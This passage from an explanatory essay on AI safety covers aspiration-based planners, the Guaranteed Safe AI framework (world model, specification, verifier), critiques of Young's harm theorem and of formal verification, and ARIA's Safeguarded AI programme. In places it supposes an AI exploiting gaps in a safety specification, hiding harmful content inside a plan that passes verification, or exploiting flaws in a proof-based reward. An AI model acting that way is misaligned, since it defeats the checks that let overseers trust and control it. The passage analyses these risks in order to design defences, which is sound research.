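4. In the next state, it sets the new aspiration at the same relative position in that state's interval as E(a) had in the interval of the chosen action.

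#### A shopping trip

In the project's example, an agent at home can walk to a market, take the bus or stay in. The bus arrives before closing time with probability 2/3. At the market the agent buys one or two packs of three apples.

| Action | Lowest expected number of apples | Highest expected number |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | 3 | 6 |
| Take the bus | 2 | 4 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |

A maximizer would always walk and buy six. Suppose the aspiration is 2.5 apples, and the agent considers walking and staying at home. The closest values to this are 3 for walking and 0 for staying, so it walks with probability 2.5/3 = 5/6 and buys one pack if it does, which gives 2.5 apples on average.

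If the agent considers the bus instead of walking, it doesn't need to toss a coin at home, because 2.5 lies within the bus's interval, a quarter of the way from 2 to 4. If the agent reaches the market, its new aspiration is therefore a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, which is 3.75, and it buys the second pack with probability 1/4. The average is again 2/3 × 3.75 = 2.5.

The general proof works backwards from the end of the task. The coin toss in step 3 makes the average of the two actions' values equal to E. Step 4 preserves that average because each end of an action's interval is the average of the corresponding ends of the intervals for the states that may follow, including the amounts gained on the way. So the point a quarter of the way along the action's interval is the average of the points a quarter of the way along those states' intervals.

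#### What the target leaves open

The guarantee depends on the model's probabilities. If the bus really arrives in time on only half of all days, the agent brings home 1.875 apples on average and cannot detect this in advance. The guarantee also covers only the average, so a policy that brings home nothing on most days can satisfy it. The project has extended the method to target ranges, such as 2 to 3 apples, and the proof still holds.

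A target range usually allows many policies, while a maximum allows only one or a few. The designer can use this freedom to make the planner more cautious, but has to define what counts as cautious. The project tried two simple rules on an agent that needs 14 apples within a week and can pick at most six a day. One rule favoured actions that kept the aspiration near the middle of its feasible range, and the agent picked six apples on each of the first two days. The other favoured moderate daily amounts, and the agent did nothing for four days and then had to pick six on each of the last two. The project has since turned to longer-term criteria, including the distance between the final state and the starting state, which is similar to an impact measure.

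Target ranges suit some of the hospital's goals better than others. Both high and low blood pressure are harmful, so doctors want to keep it within a range. But they don't want to limit a patient's chance of a cure to between 60% and 70%. If the range extends to the highest feasible chance, the most extreme treatments are allowed again, and only the additional criteria can exclude them.

### A model, a specification and a verifier

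Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, leave the AI's own goal unspecified and check what it proposes to do. They want safety-critical AI to meet the standards of other engineering fields. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory has since reduced the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. They argue that tests alone can't assure this level of safety for AI, because the testers may miss a failure and the world may change after the test.

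Their framework has three components, each of which can be weak or strong.

| Component | Task | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Predict what follows from the AI's output | A trained simulator that nobody can interpret | Models that human experts have fully audited |
| Safety specification | Define which effects are acceptable | A panel of people who judge the system | Hand-written logic for a comprehensive idea of safety |
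| Verifier | Show how reliably the system meets the specification in the model | Improvised tests | A proof that the chance of failure is below a stated limit |

With a set of possible world models 𝓜, a specification φ and a tolerated risk δ, a strong guarantee has the form

P_M(the history satisfies φ) ≥ 1 − δ for every model M in 𝓜.

Using a set of models allows for incomplete knowledge. For example, nobody can predict exactly what a nurse will do, so the model can include everything a nurse might do, and the verifier has to show that the plan is safe in every case.

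The guarantee weakens if the true world might not be in the set. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is certainly safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ over n steps. For ε = 0.0001, this bound is about 90% over 1,000 steps but 37% over 10,000. The designer can approve the system for a short period and have it verified again before it continues.

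The verifier can check individual plans without examining the network that produced them. In earlier proposals, designers had to make sure that training had given the planner the right goal. An AI with a bad goal could still propose a harmful plan, but the plan would have to get past the verifier.

### Stating what must not happen

A safety specification can be much smaller than a description of everything people want. Dalrymple and colleagues place a specification of everything that humans might want, in all contexts, at the very top of their scale, and count many simpler ones as useful. For a delivery robot, the hospital might require that it never enters the isolation ward and never presses against a person with more than a certain force. A separate condition states the task. In LTL, the combination could be

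¬unsafe U delivered,

which requires the robot to deliver the parcel and to avoid every unsafe state until then. Engineers call this a reach-avoid problem.

A safety specification also gives the designer more room for error, because it doesn't have to separate safe from unsafe exactly, as long as everything it allows is safe. If doctors disagree about whether 40 or 60 newtons of force is dangerous, the hospital can set the limit at 20. A designer could narrow the definition of a cure in the same way, but it would still have to include some states in which the patient is well. A safety specification can exclude nearly everything and remain correct, though the system then becomes less useful.

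Dalrymple and colleagues require a specification that a system can satisfy completely, so it can't include a quantity for which more is always better. This requirement alone wouldn't stop Soares's broom, whose score also has a maximum. The tolerated risk δ helps more, because a plan passes once its risk is no higher than δ and gains nothing from further precautions.

However, an AI that searches for the most effective plan within the rules will exploit whatever the rules omit. If the hospital's specification limits force and forbids entering the isolation ward but sets no limit on noise, the fastest plan may wake every patient. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result about incomplete goals applies here too, with the specification as an extra constraint. The specification protects only what it covers, so the AI can sacrifice anything else to pursue its goal.

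A designer who tries to close this gap by forbidding "harm" must define harm and what it means to cause it. The paper acknowledges that proxies for harm can fail when an AI optimizes against them. It also suggests a logical formula that includes networks trained to recognize human concepts, which would depend on solving ontology identification.

The examples in their paper show how much the difficulty of writing a specification varies. For translating a program from C to Rust, the specification is that both programs do the same thing and that the new one lacks certain security flaws. A logician could write most of this down. For a medical agent, the specification is that it should diagnose diseases precisely and recommend effective treatments, using a model of the human body. This is the original problem of defining a cure, and it is no easier here.

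Even for software, ruling out harm to others is harder than proving that a program does its job. In an online discussion of these proposals, a programmer imagined software whose harmless-looking messages trigger an unknown bug in a database server elsewhere on the internet. A proof that excludes this would need a model of every system the software might contact. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the framework, replied that people should design infrastructure, including the systems under attack, so that its safety can be proved. That could work for a new hospital network, but would take much longer for the old equipment connected to it.

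### Is every specification of harm incomplete?

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, claims that no specification can fully capture harm, however much data or computing power its designers have. The argument uses information theory. Let O be the true classification of cases as harmful or harmless, and I the information in the specification. The entropy H(O) measures, in bits, how uncertain someone is about O before consulting the specification. The mutual information I(O; I) measures how much of this uncertainty the specification removes. Young's theorem is

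I(O; I) < H(O).

In the proof, harm is external to the specification and so contains information that the specification lacks. A perfect specification would contain all of that information, which is a contradiction.

The first step assumes the theorem's conclusion. H(O) − I(O; I) is by definition the uncertainty about harm that remains once the specification is known, so claiming that harm contains information missing from the specification is the same as claiming that this difference is above zero. *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (Young, 2025) states the theorem for any external concept with H(O) > 0 and bases it on the data processing inequality, under which processing data can't add information about its source. But this inequality only shows that I(O; I) is at most H(O), and allows the two to be equal.

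In Go, H(O) and I(O; I) are equal. If Black has won half of a large collection of final boards, H(O) is 1 bit. Tromp and Taylor's rules exist outside any particular program, but a program that applies them identifies the winner every time, so I(O; I) is also 1 bit. A concept can therefore be specified even if it is external to the specification.

The theorem does hold under a different assumption, that people disagree about some cases even when they know all the facts. Young gives the example of a doctor who can treat either five patients with moderate injuries or one with severe injuries. If O is the verdict of a randomly chosen person and X is a complete description of the case, then

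I(O; I) ≤ I(O; X) = H(O) − H(O | X) < H(O),

because the specification can use only the facts of the case, and these don't determine the verdict. Here the data processing inequality does the work.

This version is correct, but it doesn't show that safety is unattainable. Suppose everyone considers 45% of cases harmful and 45% harmless, and people are evenly divided about the other 10%. H(O) is 1 bit, and no specification can provide more than 0.9. A cautious specification forbids both the harmful and the disputed cases. It provides only about 0.76 bits, yet it never allows anything that anyone considers harmful. However, the system can't act in the disputed cases, which is a problem for the doctor, who harms someone by doing nothing.

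Young proposes the ratio I(O; I)/H(O) as a measure of alignment, and calls systems with a lower ratio more dangerous. The cautious specification has a ratio of 0.76. If nobody disagrees and half of all cases are harmful, another specification that misclassifies one in 1,000 harmful cases and one in 1,000 harmless cases has a ratio of 0.99, but a planner could seek out the harmful cases that it allows. The ratio doesn't measure safety under optimization because it averages over ordinary cases.

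Young recommends building systems that recognize their own uncertainty and adding physical limits on a machine's speed, force and reach that work whatever its software does. This advice doesn't depend on the theorem. If a robot arm's motor can't exert more than 20 newtons, the arm won't crush a hand even if its designers never defined harm, though it can still give a patient the wrong tablet.

### Critics of Guaranteed Safe AI

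Other critics focus on the world model. Andrew Dickson raises five objections in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, and Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, adds several in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the framework, answers both.

#### Proofs and the physical world

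Dickson's main objection is that a proof applies to symbols and not to the world. Engineers used formal verification to show that the software of the Mars lander Perseverance wouldn't fail because of its own bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk. Perfect software would then reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

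The response is that every guarantee is relative to a model, but the model doesn't have to be exact. For example, a model that predicts only that a temperature will be below 50 degrees can be correct without predicting the exact temperature. Researchers call such a model a sound overapproximation if it includes everything that can really happen, and possibly more. During operation, the system can also compare sensor readings with the model and switch to a simpler, safer controller if they differ.

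This is a good answer to the demand for exactness, but no proof can show that the model allows for everything, so that remains a scientific judgement. One of the response's own examples is a table-tennis robot that learned in a simulation, which modelled the rubber of the bat as three imaginary springs. The simulation was good enough for the robot to beat most people, but it had no certified limit on its error. Monitoring helps only if it detects the error while there is still time to react.

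Hatfield-Dodds thinks the framework mostly moves the problem into the world model. He would rather people list the dangers and examine each one directly. The response is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and this one makes them explicit so others can challenge them. Both can be right, because making an assumption explicit makes it easier to check but no more likely to be true.

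#### Biology as a test case

Some proponents want machines that make DNA to come with a proof that they can't produce anything dangerous. Dickson argues that predicting exactly what a new virus does to people would require simulating a whole body for years. In 2022, researchers simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need data on the body's initial state, and Google's map of one millionth of a human brain takes up 1.4 petabytes. Hatfield-Dodds estimates that the proposal would require a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

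The response proposes the narrower question of whether any of the virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell. Answering it requires a model of a tiny patch of the cell's surface instead of a whole body. A test based on this question would also reject some useful gene therapies, as expected of a cautious specification.

The narrower question makes the calculation far smaller, though still beyond present methods. But it replaces "harmful" with "able to enter a cell", and Dickson had already pointed out that a DNA sequence can cause harm in other ways, for example if someone inserts it into a cell with gene-editing tools. The designers would have to think of all these ways and add a condition for each.

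#### How strong the guarantees are and how long they last

Dickson expects rough estimates over short periods, not proofs that failure is impossible. According to the response, this is a false choice because a proof can also establish that the risk is at most 1%, and short periods may be enough. In one design, a powerful controller runs a system, with a simple, trusted controller as backup. The verifier only has to show that, two steps from now, the trusted controller could still bring the system back to safety. If the verifier can't show this, the trusted controller takes over immediately.

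A hospital robot in a corridor can use this design because it can nearly always stop, but a surgical robot halfway through an operation may have no safe state to return to within two steps. The method works best in settings where people already know how to stop safely.

A very capable AI might also hide something harmful in a plan that meets the specification. One proposed response is to require a proof that the plan is the only correct solution. The AI could then only give that answer or none, a choice that conveys at most one bit. Few practical tasks have a single correct solution, so the proposal also allows a weaker limit on how much choice the AI has.

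#### Neural networks, timing and trust

Hatfield-Dodds points out that even a small language model has billions of parameters, far more than verification tools can handle. Proofs that treat the computer's rounded numbers as exact would be irrelevant, because rounding causes real errors. These objections defeat plans to verify the network itself, but they have less force against the framework's main design, which checks the network's outputs.

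Both critics doubt that better AI will solve the remaining problems. Dickson accepts that it will help with proofs but sees less evidence that it can help with models and specifications. He expects that only a superintelligent AI could help with those, which would be too late. The response describes AI assistants that would suggest parts of a model or search for surprising consequences of a specification, with people still able to check the result. Provers have improved quickly, as AlphaProof and the systems that overtook it show, but success at mathematics is weak evidence that an AI can write a correct model of a hospital.

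Dickson also asks how anyone would know that a physical machine matches the one described in the proof. Its wiring might be faulty, or someone might have added a backdoor. The response relies on cryptography and tamper-resistant hardware, which could let inspectors trust one another's results, but someone would first have to build and inspect that hardware.

Hatfield-Dodds also objects to using AI only to write verified tools. He argues that ordinary software can't match machine learning at many tasks, and that a tool becomes an agent once someone repeatedly asks it for the best action and sends the answer to a robot. He still wants formal verification as one method among several.

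The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest about where the framework applies. The response recommends it for areas that science understands well and where small causes don't have unpredictable effects, such as electrical grids and supply chains. It excludes chatbots, most problems that depend on what individual people do, and AI that could discover new physical principles by calculation alone. By this standard, a hospital could hope for guarantees about its power supply, but not about its cancer patients or their doctors, because both are too complicated.

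### What people have verified so far

The strongest results are in software, where the specification and the program are both formal objects.

| System | What people have proved | What the proof doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|
| seL4, the core of an operating system | The code meets its formal specification | Faults in the hardware |
| Perseverance's onboard software | Its own bugs won't make it fail | The landing |
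| Some robots and drones | The controller stays in a safe region, or the chance of a collision is below a limit | Conditions outside the model |
| A small algorithm learned by an AI | It adds any numbers correctly, including numbers it never saw in training | Larger networks |

The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes an automatic method that extracted the algorithm from a trained system as ordinary Python code. The researchers then proved the algorithm correct in Dafny, a programming language designed for verification. They describe this as a toy example, but it shows that people can sometimes replace a neural network with a readable program instead of verifying the network directly.

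HACMS, a US military research programme, also built software that attackers found much harder to break into. Such work has required a great deal of expert labour, so most software still has no proof. These specifications all concern the behaviour of a program or machine in a limited setting. None defines harm in general or describes a desired state of a person or society.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

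The best-known attempt to put the framework into practice is Safeguarded AI, a programme that David Dalrymple directs and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds. One part, TA1, was to build tools for writing models and specifications and for checking proofs, mainly for systems in which software controls physical equipment. Another part, TA2, was to develop specialized AI that could use them.

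In November 2025 ARIA announced a change of course in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), cancelling the second phase of TA2 shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explains that general AI models had improved faster than he expected when he designed the programme, and would probably soon have many of the abilities TA2 was meant to develop. He had already thought it more likely than not that ARIA would select no team.

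ARIA decided to extend TA1 instead, so the tools are now also meant for verifying software and hardware and for auditing systems of several AI agents. Dalrymple gives two reasons for the new areas. He expects AI to change society sooner, so the programme needs results sooner, and researchers can test ideas faster in software than in physical systems. He also wants people to be able to oversee AI that does long research tasks by itself.

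The change moves the programme towards the area where its critics already expected formal methods to work, so success with the new projects would be only weak evidence that the framework can handle a hospital or an economy. The change doesn't show that Dalrymple has accepted the critics' arguments about physical systems, since he gives the speed of AI progress as his reason.

ARIA plans to release the tools as open source, partly so that AI companies can train models with them. A reward for proving code correct is harder to exploit than a reward for passing tests, though the model can still benefit from a mistake in the specification.

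Dalrymple's leading candidate for a first demonstration is a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which now send commands over the internet that once travelled through private wires. Part of its specification might be

□(delivered → authorized),

meaning that every command it delivers comes from an authorized sender. A firewall that meets this condition would block a forged command to open a dam. It would still deliver the same command from an authorized operator who had made a mistake, or from an AI agent that the operator had allowed to use the account.
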